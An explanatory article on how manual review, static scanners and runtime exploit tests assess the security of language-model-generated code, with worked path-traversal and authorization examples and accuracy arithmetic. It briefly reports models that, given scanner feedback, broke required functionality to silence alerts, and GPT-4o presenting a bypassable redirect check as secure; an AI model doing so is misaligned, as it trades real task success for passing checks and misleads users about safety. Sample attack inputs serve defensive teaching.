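# Manual Review, Static Scanning and Runtime Scanning as Ways to Assess the Security of Generated Code

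## What is being assessed, and how do the three methods differ?

Generated code is program text that a language model writes, from a single function to a whole application. Much of it works, but working code can still contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as handing over another customer's records. People look for these flaws in three main ways. In manual review, an expert reads the code, attacks the running program by hand, or does both. A static scanner searches the code without running it. A runtime test runs the program and monitors its behaviour. These methods often give different results for the same program, so a published figure such as "40% of generated programs are insecure" depends on the method as well as the model.

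### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Most studies sort their findings by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. An earlier version (MITRE, 2009) describes a weakness as a general type of developer error that sometimes has no security relevance. It becomes a vulnerability when it is in deployed software, where attackers may reach it, and the conditions are right.

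Scanner alerts are easy to mistake for vulnerabilities because scanner rules carry CWE numbers. An alert labelled CWE-22 means only that the tool matched a pattern that often accompanies a vulnerability. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), an experiment on generated code for tasks involving money, time and access, audited a sample of automated findings and counted a finding as correct only if the flagged code was the named defect in its context.

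### An example with two flaws

One example is a small Python web application that stores files for its users. The function below is an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests. A logged-in user supplies a file name, and the program returns the file.

```python
@app.get("/files")
@login_required
def get_file():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name)
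    return send_file(path)
```

For ordinary requests the code does its job. It also has two flaws.

One vulnerability is path traversal (CWE-22). In a file path, ".." means "go up one folder". If a program serves files from `/srv/uploads` and a user asks for `../../etc/passwd`, the program builds the path `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`. The operating system resolves this to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's accounts. MITRE's *CWE-22* entry describes nearly the same attack and adds that Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder in front of the supplied name when that name is itself a complete path. A request for `/etc/passwd` therefore succeeds even if a filter strips out "../".

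The other is a missing ownership check. The program confirms that the user has logged in but doesn't check whether the user owns the requested file, so Bob can request `alice-payslip.pdf` and receive it. MITRE classifies the absent check generally as CWE-862 (missing authorization), and more specifically as CWE-639 when a user can reach another user's data by changing the key that identifies it. MITRE's example for *CWE-639* is an invoice lookup that is protected against injection but still displays any customer's invoice to anyone who enters its number. Similarly, confining `get_file` to its folder would not alone stop Bob from reading Alice's payslip.

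A reader can't tell from the six lines alone whether either flaw is a vulnerability, because that also depends on who can reach the endpoint and what the folder holds. If only an administrator can reach the endpoint, and that administrator may already read every file on the machine, path traversal is at worst a bug; MITRE makes this allowance in its entry. If the folder holds public brochures, there is no ownership to check. The example assumes ordinary users and private files, so both flaws are vulnerabilities.

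### What each method takes in and what it reports

In manual review, an expert examines the source code, often alongside a running copy of the program, using whatever they can learn about its purpose. They give a reasoned judgement, either that a flaw is present and how to exploit it, or that they found none in the time available. Expert time is the scarce resource. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) credits manual analysis with finding flaws that depend on an application's business logic, meaning its rules about who may do what, but also cites research that found its effectiveness highly variable. For example, a reviewer has a good chance of noticing that no line in `get_file` refers to an owner if they know that uploads are private, but may miss it otherwise.

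A static scanner needs the source code and often little else. Semgrep, one of the most widely used, matches patterns in the text of a program without having to build it. Its output is a list of alerts, each linking a rule to a line and usually to a CWE number. An empty list means that no rule matched. For the path traversal in `get_file`, a scanner can follow the user's input to the call that opens the file and raise an alert there. The missing ownership check is harder to detect because the flaw is a missing line, and whether the program needs that line depends on what the files are. According to MITRE's CWE-639 entry, static analysis can find "some instances". For missing authorization in general, *CWE-862 Detail*, a copy of MITRE's entry, rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis as "Limited".

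A runtime test needs a program that runs, along with its database, files, libraries and user accounts. One kind is the exploit test, a scripted attack that counts as a finding only if it succeeds. Another is fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. Dynamic scanners probe a running web application from outside with known attacks. BaxBench, a benchmark of generated web back ends, uses exploit tests. According to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), its evaluator builds and launches each application in an isolated sandbox and then sends real requests to it.

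A successful exploit is strong evidence that the program is vulnerable in the tested set-up, but a failed one shows only that the attacks somebody wrote did not work. A test can expose the path traversal in `get_file` by requesting `../../etc/passwd` and looking for the contents of that file in the reply. The missing ownership check will go undetected unless the test's author thinks to create two accounts, upload a file from one and request it from the other.

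### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the file endpoint and 40 of them are vulnerable. A scanner flags 30 of the 100. Each version falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is vulnerable and whether the scanner flagged it.

| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 30 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 50 (true negatives) | 70 |
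| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Four rates summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable: 20 of 30, or 67%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of vulnerable programs that the scanner flags: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of secure programs that it leaves alone: 50 of 60, or 83%.
- Prevalence is the share of all programs that are vulnerable: 40%. It describes the batch of programs and has nothing to do with the scanner.

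A precision of 67% means little until it is compared with the prevalence, the share of programs that are vulnerable. A tool that flagged 30 programs at random would hit about 12 vulnerable ones, for a precision of 40%, which equals the prevalence. The scanner in the table is informative because its precision exceeds 40%. In a batch where 67 of 100 programs were vulnerable, random flagging would be expected to reach 67% too. Precision divided by prevalence always equals recall divided by the share of programs flagged, so either ratio can serve as the check. Both are 1.67 here (67/40 and 50/30), whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the flag carries no information.

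Prevalence also directly affects precision. If the scanner's recall and specificity stay the same but only 10 of 100 programs are vulnerable, it flags 5 of those 10 and 15 of the 90 secure ones, and its precision drops to 25%. Precision figures from two datasets are therefore comparable only if the prevalence is similar.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit, a scanner for Python, with independent security verdicts on three benchmarks. On BaxBench, 41.0% of the working applications generated by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were exploitable, compared with 38.6% of those that a scanner had flagged, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall.

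High recall or precision can also be uninformative. On RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks that were included only if a scanner flagged a solution to them, the scanners' recall for the same model was 93.8%. But they flagged 89.6% of all working programs, secure or not, and their precision (47.6%) barely exceeded prevalence (45.5%). On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with security tests for each task, precision for another model reached 83.3%, but 87.3% of that model's working programs were insecure. The SecEvalPlus precision is based on only six flagged programs, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

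Combined scores have the same problem. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran scanners on vulnerable C and C++ code and on the repaired versions. Semgrep had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), even though it flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code (47.9% of cases versus 46.5%).

### The reference standard

The table of 100 programs can only be filled in if we already know which 40 are vulnerable. In a real study, researchers have to find this out with some method, which makes errors of its own. They treat its verdicts as true when they score other methods, and these verdicts are called the reference standard. Lunghi and colleagues used a different reference standard for each benchmark: security tests on SecEvalPlus, live exploits on BaxBench, and a model judge (a language model that decides whether code is secure) on RiskyPy.

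When a study uses runtime tests as its reference, it misses vulnerabilities that the tests don't cover. For example, a version of `get_file` might block path traversal but omit the ownership check. If the reference test tries only "../" attacks, the program passes and the study records it as secure. The study then counts a reviewer's correct report of the missing check as a false positive. Errors in the reference are thus counted as errors in the method being assessed, which makes a method look worse for finding vulnerabilities that the reference misses.

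Human labels are limited in a different way, because they may cover only the weakness that reviewers were looking for. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers labeled 1,080 programs generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and found 39% of them vulnerable. The programs were generated from benchmark tasks that are each tied to a single CWE, and the reviewers checked each program only for that CWE. Firouzi and Ghafari note that a program labeled "secure" may therefore contain other weaknesses, and that the labels cannot show whether a scanner's alert about one of those is correct.

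Experts can disagree when the question is broader. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts whether each of 50 RiskyPy programs contained any vulnerability that an attacker could exploit in the context of the task. The experts gave the same answer for 33 programs. One judged 20 programs (40%) insecure, and the other judged 33 (66%) insecure. Any precision figure that a study computed from these labels would depend on which expert's labels it used.

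Some studies use a scanner's output as the reference. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared the findings of language-model agents with the output of Bandit, which it treated as the "source of truth". It set aside for human inspection any agent findings that Bandit had not reported. Because Bandit's own output is the standard, the comparison cannot show which vulnerabilities Bandit misses.

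The distortion is worst when the code was written with help from the same scanner. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of feeding scanner alerts back to a model so that it could correct its code. The share of working, alert-free programs rose significantly in all 12 of their comparisons on RiskyPy, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2. No reference standard avoids all of these faults. A comparison is most credible when its reference does not miss the same flaws as the method it scores, and when the study states which flaws the reference covers.

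### Programs that are secure because they are broken

An attack cannot succeed against a server that never starts, so any measure that counts only successful attacks, or only alerts, favors broken code. The usual remedy is the secure-and-functional rate, which is the share of all generated programs that both do the task and pass the security check.

Lunghi and colleagues used BaxBench, whose tasks require each application to accept connections on all network addresses so that the tests can reach it. A Semgrep rule flags that setting. When the researchers passed Semgrep's alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash during generation, the share of applications that were successfully attacked fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, because many could no longer be reached. The share that were both secure and functional fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Another feedback method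 reduced successful attacks to zero but left only 2.4% of the applications working.

The security rate also depends on the denominator. For the same model without any feedback, 59% of the working applications, which are the ones a developer might keep after testing, resisted every exploit. Since 65.9% of all applications worked, the share of requests that produced a functional and secure application was 38.9% (0.659 × 0.59).

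Egli and Balebako require code to pass functional tests before any security analysis. Without such a step, security rankings are hard to interpret. In *LLMSecCode*, Rydén, Schiller and colleagues (2024) found that the model with the best security score, Llama 2 7B Chat, was not the best at solving coding tasks. Its score of 76.5% was the share of responses in which the tools found no vulnerability. Such a score cannot distinguish careful code from code too broken or trivial to trigger an alert.

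### Where the practice began

Much of the current practice goes back to a study of GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 incomplete programs, each written so that completing it could easily introduce one particular weakness, and had Copilot finish them. They judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable.

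That figure combines results from static scanning and manual review. In the main experiment of 54 scenarios, GitHub's static scanner CodeQL marked the completions for 40 and the researchers marked the other 14 by hand. The manual cases included missing authentication, unsafe file uploads and weak password storage, where the verdict depends on context that CodeQL could not examine. The researchers also marked all 18 hardware-design scenarios by hand. They checked each completion only for the CWE that its scenario targeted, and did not check whether an attacker could exploit the weakness or whether the code did its task.

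Pearce and colleagues tested for one of the file endpoint's two flaws, path traversal. One scenario asked for a web handler that returns an image whose name the user supplies, and CodeQL flagged 5 of the 23 valid completions as vulnerable to path traversal. They left out the other flaw, missing authorization, because they considered it usually an architectural fault rather than a specific coding error.

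Later work often kept the scanner but dropped manual review. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static tools to evaluate the code, and four of these involved no manual inspection. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human-written and AI-generated code, measuring security with Semgrep alone and using the CWE labels of Semgrep's rules unchanged. *SecDrift* (2026) counted a program as vulnerable if either Bandit or Semgrep raised any alert. It acknowledges that its "vulnerability rate" is a static-analysis flag rate, which does not establish that anyone could exploit the code.

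## How do static scanners reach a verdict, and why do they err?

A static scanner checks a program against a set of patterns that describe dangerous code and raises an alert wherever one matches. Scanners differ in how much of the program a pattern can cover, from a single call to a path through many files. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, three scanners common in studies of generated code, differ in this way.

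### Patterns in the syntax tree

According to Lunghi and colleagues, Bandit turns a Python program into an abstract syntax tree and runs security plugins on it. The tree is a nested outline of the code in which every function, assignment and call is a node. One plugin flags calls that start another program by passing text to the system's command shell. Another looks for database queries built by string formatting. Each plugin examines a node and its immediate surroundings, which makes Bandit fast.

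In the file endpoint `get_file`, the tree contains a lookup in `request.args`, a call to `os.path.join` and a call to `send_file`. Each is harmless alone and common in web applications. The danger comes from how they connect, which no Bandit plugin describes, so Bandit passes the function. When *SecDrift* sorted Bandit's rules by CWE number, the rule it listed for path traversal (CWE-22) was B108, which looks for hard-coded temporary folders such as `/tmp`. A study that relies on Bandit alone can therefore list CWE-22 as covered and still miss a textbook case like `get_file`.

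### Declarative rules

Semgrep keeps its rules outside the tool, in short text files that look like the code they are meant to match. A rule can also name a source, where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink, a call that becomes dangerous if such data reaches it. Following the data from one to the other is known as taint analysis. Shortened to its core, a rule for the file endpoint would read:

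```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - pattern: request.args[...]
pattern-sinks:
  - pattern: send_file(...)
```

The three dots stand for any content. Semgrep finds the source in the first line of the function body, marks `name` as untrusted, and carries the mark over to `path`. It then finds `path` inside the sink and raises an alert.

This works because the whole route lies inside one function. The free edition of Semgrep can't follow data beyond a single function, which makes it fast "at the cost of coverage and precision", according to Semgrep's documentation. If the model had put the call to `send_file` in a helper function, the source would be in one function and the sink in another, and the free edition would raise no alert. Semgrep's paid product follows data across functions by default and across files as an option, which takes longer.

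### Tracking data across functions

CodeQL stores the program in a relational database, and its rules are queries on that database. Its rule for path traversal handles `get_file` roughly as follows:

1. The query collects the sources. CodeQL has a model of Flask, the web framework used here, which lists request parameters as remote input, so `request.args["name"]` is one.
2. The assignment passes the untrusted value to `name`.
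3. A model of `os.path.join` records that the result contains its arguments, so `path` is untrusted too.
4. `send_file` opens the file that `path` names, which makes it a sink.
5. The query looks for a sanitizer on the route, meaning a step that makes the value safe. It finds none and reports the whole route from source to sink.

GitHub's documentation of this rule, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, gives an almost identical example, a web handler that joins a request parameter to an image folder. The database records which function calls which, so the query would still succeed if the five steps were spread over several files. However, building the database takes time, which ruled out CodeQL for Lunghi and colleagues because they ran a scanner after every line that a model wrote.

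### Why no general rule covers the ownership check

None of the three designs catches the missing ownership check in `get_file`, because a missing check often leaves no pattern to match, as noted in *SPLASH* (2026), a study of how to locate security flaws in generated programs. A rule could flag any endpoint that returns a file without comparing the file's owner with the logged-in user, but it would also flag every site that serves public brochures. The rule would have to recognise the comparison when it is there, and projects record ownership in different ways, such as in a database column or by giving each user a folder.

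Within a single project the rule is easy to write. If the team has a function called `owns_file`, someone can write a query that requires every path to `send_file` to pass through it. A tool might also infer the policy when nine endpoints call `owns_file`, and flag a tenth that does not. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviews 246 static security analysers from the research literature, and 24 of the papers mention access control. Such analysers often test whether a permission check comes before access to a sensitive resource. All of these methods need a surrounding project, which a lone generated function doesn't have.

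### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking is a stricter static method. The tool starts from a property that the program should always satisfy, for example that it never writes outside an array, and searches for an input that breaks it. As *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ code by AI and human authors, explains, the tool translates the program and the property into a logical formula that covers all execution paths up to a given loop depth. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. Consider this fragment of C, where `n` comes from the user:

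```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The array has positions 0 to 3. Suppose the tool unrolls the loop five times and uses a solver to search for a value of `n` that leads to a write outside the array. The solver returns `n = 4`, because the fifth pass writes to `a[4]`. This value is a counterexample, a concrete input that a developer can trace to the fault. If the tool had unrolled the loop only four times, it would have found nothing. A clean result therefore holds only up to the number of passes unrolled, although some tools add an inductive proof that can extend it to any number of passes.

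Work on generated code repeatedly uses ESBMC, an open-source model checker. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), an early study of AI-written C programs, used it and lists array bounds, invalid pointers, integer overflow, division by zero and memory leaks among its automatic checks. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), a comparison of models on C code, chose ESBMC because it solved the most tasks in the results of a 2023 verification competition when each program got no more than 10 to 30 seconds. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool's development, describes a repair system that passes the checker's counterexample to a language model, then reruns the checker on the new code.

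None of the properties on that list is about who may read a file. ESBMC also accepts user-written assertions, so a person could state that the file must belong to the requester, but they would again be supplying the policy by hand.

Library code is another obstacle. ESBMC replaces the C++ standard library with simplified models. *Decalage* (2026) ran ESBMC on C++ from small language models and found that 96 of the 123 violations in the initial round (78%) were inside the library models. The study did not count these as defects in the generated code. The other 27 were in the generated code and included arithmetic overflows and faulty pointer accesses. ESBMC gave no verdict for some functions because it ran out of time or could not process the code.

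Model checking does not replace running the program, even for memory errors. *The Illusion of Safety* compared model checking with sanitizers, which add checks to a program and report violations as it runs. Of the programs that at least one method flagged, both flagged about 7% (a Jaccard index of 0.07). Model checking covers every input up to the loop bound, whereas sanitizers cover only the paths that a test executes.

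### Why every scanner must err

No scanner can avoid both false positives and false negatives on all programs. Suppose an endpoint runs a program P that only computes something, then returns whichever file the user asks for. The endpoint is vulnerable exactly when P eventually finishes, so a perfect scanner could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The proof doesn't establish how often scanners err on ordinary code. A scanner can still avoid one kind of error, since a tool that flags everything never misses a vulnerability.

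Designers choose approximations that move errors from one side to the other. Of the papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, 52 name approximations as a limitation. One example is a taint analysis that marks a whole array as untrusted once a single untrusted value is in it. Applied to file names, it looks like this:

```python
parts = ["welcome.pdf", name]
send_file(parts[0])
```

This code always returns `welcome.pdf`, so an alert would be a false positive. A scanner that never marks arrays avoids the alert but also misses `send_file(parts[1])`, which is vulnerable. Tracking each position separately gives the right result in both cases but takes more computation, and it fails when the program calculates the position at run time.

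Users of a scanner make a similar choice when they set its thresholds. Bandit attaches a severity and a confidence level to each alert. *SecDrift* counted alerts from low confidence upwards, while Lunghi and colleagues required at least medium severity and medium confidence. A program whose only Bandit alert has low confidence therefore counts as vulnerable in *SecDrift* but clean in Lunghi and colleagues' study.

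### Causes of false negatives

The simplest reason a scanner misses a weakness is that it has no rule for it. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* that CodeQL's rules do not cover the full CWE list. Research tools cover far fewer CWEs, and the analysers in Hermann and colleagues' survey detect 2.75 on average. Adding a second scanner may not fill the gap. Lunghi and colleagues found that Bandit and Semgrep share rules for the patterns that dominate their benchmarks, such as running text as code with `eval`, and that the two tools' flag rates rose and fell together on one benchmark.

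A rule may exist and still be incomplete. In JavaScript, objects inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype, and an attacker who can change the prototype changes every object that inherits from it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, examined an expert's query for this weakness, which took about three weeks to draft and another month to refine. It looks for code that fetches the prototype in one statement and changes it in another:

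```javascript
p = obj["__proto__"];
p["toString"] = "Hacked";
```

An attacker can evade the query by writing `obj["__proto__"]["toString"] = "Hacked"` on a single line, and the official CodeQL queries had the same gap. Li and colleagues had a language model write queries for 12 types of vulnerability and found 46 patterns that the experts had missed. The scanners' maintainers have since adopted five. Experts did better on vulnerabilities that required high-level reasoning, so the two sets of rules had different gaps.

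Taint analysis also depends on its lists of sources and sinks. If the untrusted data enters by a route that is not on the list, the scanner has nothing to follow. This probably explains an example that Dai and colleagues present as a vulnerability CodeQL overlooked. The task asked for a function that runs a given backup script and logs the start time, end time and exit status. The relevant lines of the generated answer are these:

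```python
def task_func(script_name, log_file):
    if not os.path.isfile(script_name):
        ...
    result = subprocess.run(['bash', script_name])
```

CodeQL raised no alert, even with GitHub's extended rules for command injection (CWE-78). Dai and colleagues count this as a miss because the function executes a script from the user without checking it for malicious commands. In the code available to the scanner, `script_name` is just a function parameter, and there is no web request or other remote input.

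This is probably not a flaw. In command injection, an attacker's text changes the command that a program runs. Here the function passes the script's name as a separate item in a list, so no shell interprets it. A name such as `backup.sh; rm -rf /` would refer to a file with that exact name, and the function first checks that the file exists. The script itself could still be harmful, but the task was to run it, so every correct solution carries that risk. A filter for "malicious commands" would have trouble with backup scripts, which routinely copy and delete files.

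Whether the function is dangerous depends on who chooses `script_name`. If an administrator's nightly job calls it, there is no attacker. If a web form lets strangers upload a file and then name it, they can take over the server. The code doesn't show which case applies, so calling the lack of a CodeQL warning a false negative assumes an attacker who wasn't in the task description.

The redirect check that Firouzi and Ghafari describe is a much clearer miss, because the check's only purpose is to keep visitors on one site. A redirect sends a visitor's browser to another address, so an attacker who can choose the address can make a link to a trusted site lead to a fake login page. GPT-4o wrote a regular expression meant to restrict redirects to `example.com`, but the code never validated the host name. In a web address, anything between the slashes and an "@" sign is a user name, so `https://example.com@evil.com`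 leads to `evil.com`. Firouzi and Ghafari warn that such an address may still pass the check. The static tools flagged nothing, and the model often offered the same code as a secure solution.

A partial check is hard for a scanner because its designers must decide what counts as a sanitizer. If any comparison with an approved pattern is enough, weak checks silence the alert. If none is enough, the scanner also flags programs whose checks are sound. GitHub's page on path traversal shows how easily a weak check gets through. Its recommended solution first resolves the ".." parts of the path and then tests how the result begins. Adapted to the file endpoint, it reads:

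```python
path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join("/srv/uploads", name))
if not path.startswith("/srv/uploads"):
    abort(403)
```

This form can let an unsafe path through, although the page labels it as good and states that the resulting path is safe whatever the user enters. Suppose the server also has a folder `/srv/uploads-old`. A request for `../uploads-old/payroll.csv` resolves to `/srv/uploads-old/payroll.csv`, which passes because it begins with `/srv/uploads`. Testing for `/srv/uploads/`, with the final slash, prevents this, but a scanner that accepts the test without the slash will not report the flaw.

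### Causes of false positives

Static scanners raise false alarms when a rule matches code that is harmless in context. Two examples are random numbers in a mock payment and database queries with safe parameters, both from generated web back ends of the kind Khan (2026) studied in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*.

A parameterised query keeps the user's data apart from the text of the database command, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. A program may still assemble part of the command with string formatting, as in this lookup of several files at once:

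```python
marks = ",".join("?" * len(ids))
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM files WHERE id IN ({marks})", ids)
```

The formatting inserts only question marks, and the code passes the user's values separately in `ids`. A rule that matches any SQL text built by formatting still flags it. Taint analysis would avoid this false alarm if it could determine that only the number of question marks depends on the user.

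The same call to a random number generator can be safe or dangerous depending on its use. Python's ordinary random generator is predictable, so an attacker may be able to guess a password-reset code made with it. In a mock payment, the generator only produces a transaction number or decides whether the pretend payment succeeds, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing the result. The scanner's rule matches the call in both programs, and telling them apart requires knowing what the number is for. The alert on the mock code would become correct if somebody later used that code to handle real payments.

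Semgrep's alert about the listen address in BaxBench is a different kind of false alarm, because the specification requires the setting that the rule forbids. Lunghi and colleagues passed this alert to models and told them to put the task first, but the models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases.

However, an alert can be correct even when the task requires the flagged behavior. Another Semgrep rule flags programs that fetch a web address computed at run time, and many RiskyPy tasks require this. Such a program may do what its user wanted and still let an attacker reach machines on an internal network. As with the backup script, a reviewer has to check who supplies the input and what the program can reach.

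### What is different about generated code

CodeQL and similar tools are designed to analyse whole projects, while many benchmarks ask a model for one function. A lone function often has no web request for a taint rule to start from, no callers to show which values can arrive, and no neighbouring endpoints from which a tool could infer a policy. Without this context, the scanner may miss a vulnerability or raise an alert about one that a check in the caller would prevent. Some benchmarks reduce the problem by supplying some of the surrounding code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses security prompts that include package declarations, variable definitions and function signatures, so that the completed program should compile.

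Some generated code fails to compile, and a scanner reports nothing on code it cannot parse. Code that does parse can still be empty. Dai and colleagues show an example in which a method for safer generation reduced a working program with path traversal flaws to an import and a function declaration, which passes every scanner.

Sun and colleagues follow a common practice and discard non-compiling programs and exact duplicates before CodeQL examines the rest. Their security ratio is

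$$SR = \frac{N_{sec}}{N_t - N_{np} - N_d}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of completions, $N_{np}$ the number that do not compile, $N_d$ the number of duplicates, and $N_{sec}$ the number of remaining programs that CodeQL classifies as secure. The filter solves the parsing problem, but it changes what the figure measures. Suppose a model answers a prompt 25 times. Five answers do not compile, 11 are copies of the same vulnerable program, and nine are distinct and secure. Removing ten duplicates leaves ten programs, of which nine are secure, for a ratio of 90%. Yet a developer who asks once has a 36% chance (9 of 25) of receiving a program that compiles and is secure. The ratio describes the variety of programs a model can write, and it can look good for a model that keeps returning to one bad answer.

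### From alerts to exploits

Hermann and colleagues also recorded whether each paper reported that the vulnerabilities its analyser found were real. Only 11.8% of the 246 papers claim to have found an exploitable vulnerability. In 18.3%, a finding had been confirmed by the developers of the scanned software or listed in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

The survey shows that researchers rarely take the step from a matched pattern to a working attack. A buffer overflow, for instance, matters to an attacker only if malicious input can reach the faulty line, and standard overflow checks do not usually test that. The 88% figure is a share of papers, so it does not measure how many alerts are false or how many analysers find nothing exploitable. A paper that makes no claim of exploitability may simply not have tried an attack. Most evaluations set out to show that a tool works at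 all, typically on a small set of programs that its authors picked, and only 43 papers report precision and 39 recall.

The survey also has limited relevance to generated code, because it covers papers published up to the end of 2024 and tools built mainly for languages other than Python, the language of most benchmarks for secure code generation. C and C++ account for 99 of the analysers, Java for 86 and Python for only six.

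## How well do static scanners agree with human reviewers on generated code?

Researchers can measure how often scanners err on generated code by labeling a set of programs by hand and comparing their labels with the scanners' verdicts program by program, but few have published such a comparison. Firouzi and Ghafari found that even papers with manual review rarely report how the reviewers' verdicts differed from the tools'. In one paper they surveyed, on Copilot code in Python and JavaScript projects, two people inspected code that scanners had flagged. The paper reports how well the two agreed with each other but not how often they overruled the scanners. In another, a program counted as vulnerable if a reviewer, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it, so the verdicts were combined rather than compared.

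### Scanner verdicts on 1,080 labelled programs

Firouzi and Ghafari compared static scanning with human review on 1,080 GPT-4o programs, 39% of which their reviewers judged vulnerable. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 Python tasks, which target entries in the CWE Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The model criticised and revised its own code before giving each answer. A doctoral student and a master's student checked the programs, supervised by a faculty expert. One student labelled every program, and the other labelled one per task.

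Against these labels, CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52. From these rates, we can rebuild the outcome tables to within a few programs. If 39% of 1,080 programs are vulnerable, then 421 are vulnerable and 659 are secure. CodeQL flagged 34% of the 421, which is 143. Those 143 made up 67% of its flags, so it flagged about 214 programs in all, 71 of them secure. The same steps give Semgrep's counts.

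| | CodeQL: vulnerable | CodeQL: secure | Semgrep: vulnerable | Semgrep: secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 143 | 71 | 227 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 278 | 588 | 194 | 449 |
| Total | 421 | 659 | 421 | 659 |

CodeQL flagged few programs and missed two thirds of the vulnerable ones. Semgrep flagged twice as many and found more than half of the vulnerable ones, but nearly half of the programs it flagged were secure. Both did better than random flagging, since CodeQL's precision was 1.7 times the share of programs that were vulnerable and Semgrep's was 1.3 times that share.

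Using CodeQL alongside Semgrep caught few additional vulnerable programs. The paper gives a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.76 for programs that both tools flagged, or about 126 vulnerable programs and 40 secure ones. Semgrep therefore caught about 126 of the 143 vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught. Counting a flag from either tool would catch 244 of the 421 vulnerable programs (58%), miss the other 177, and wrongly flag 241 secure ones.

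### Matching totals, different programs

Semgrep looks accurate if one compares only the totals. It classified 60% of the programs as secure, and the reviewers classified 61% as secure. The totals match because Semgrep's 194 misses nearly cancel its 210 false alarms. The share of programs that a scanner flags is

$$F = R \cdot P + (1 - S)(1 - P)$$

where $R$ is recall, $S$ specificity and $P$ prevalence. For Semgrep this is 0.54 × 0.39 + 0.32 × 0.61, or about 0.41. Almost half of that comes from secure programs.

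The formula also shows that comparing two models by flag rate can understate the difference between them. Suppose a better model writes half as many vulnerable programs, so that prevalence falls from 39% to 19.5%. If Semgrep's recall and specificity stay the same, its flag rate falls only from 40% to 36%, because the difference in prevalence is multiplied by $R + S - 1$, which is 0.22 for Semgrep and 0.23 for CodeQL. In practice recall and specificity would not stay the same, because models differ in the kinds of flaws they write. A shift towards flaws that a scanner has no rule for could change the flag rate more than the difference in prevalence does.

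In the rebuilt tables, Semgrep matches the reviewers on about 63% of programs and CodeQL on about 68%. The paper reports 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL, which reverses their order. Rounding in the published rates can't explain either difference. The rebuilt tables do reproduce the paper's figures for programs classified as secure, 60% by Semgrep and 80% by CodeQL, so only the stated agreement figures don't fit. The paper may have counted agreement differently. Both scanners do poorly by either set of figures, because a tool that never raised an alert would match the reviewers on 61% of programs.

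Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the two sides gave their verdicts independently at the same overall rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The rebuilt tables give about 0.25 for CodeQL and 0.22 for Semgrep, while the two student reviewers reached 0.94 with each other.

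### Could the labels be wrong?

The reviewers were students, and only one of them read the code for 972 of the 1,080 programs, so some labels are surely wrong. But CodeQL disagrees with the labels on 349 programs, and its true agreement could reach 90% only if the labels were wrong on at least 241 of those. Occasional slips would not produce that many errors. A shared misunderstanding of what counts as vulnerable could, because the ten answers to the same task are often similar and could be mislabeled together. That similarity also means the study provides less evidence than 1,080 independent programs would.

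Having a single target weakness per task is a bigger problem for precision than for recall. If the paper counted alerts about other weaknesses as flags, some of the 71 and 210 false positives may be correct alerts. The misses are less open to doubt, because the reviewers found the weakness that the task was built to provoke and the scanner raised no alert, as with the flawed redirect check from the previous section.

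### Three scanners on the same code

Dai and colleagues show how much a security score depends on the choice of scanner. They had several models complete two sets of Python tasks, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and SecCodePLT+ (1,201 tasks), and scanned the answers with CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer, another open-source scanner. On BigCodeBench, CodeQL classified nearly 100% of the programs as secure. For the model Qwen2.5-Coder, Bearer classified around 65% as secure and Bandit around 75%.

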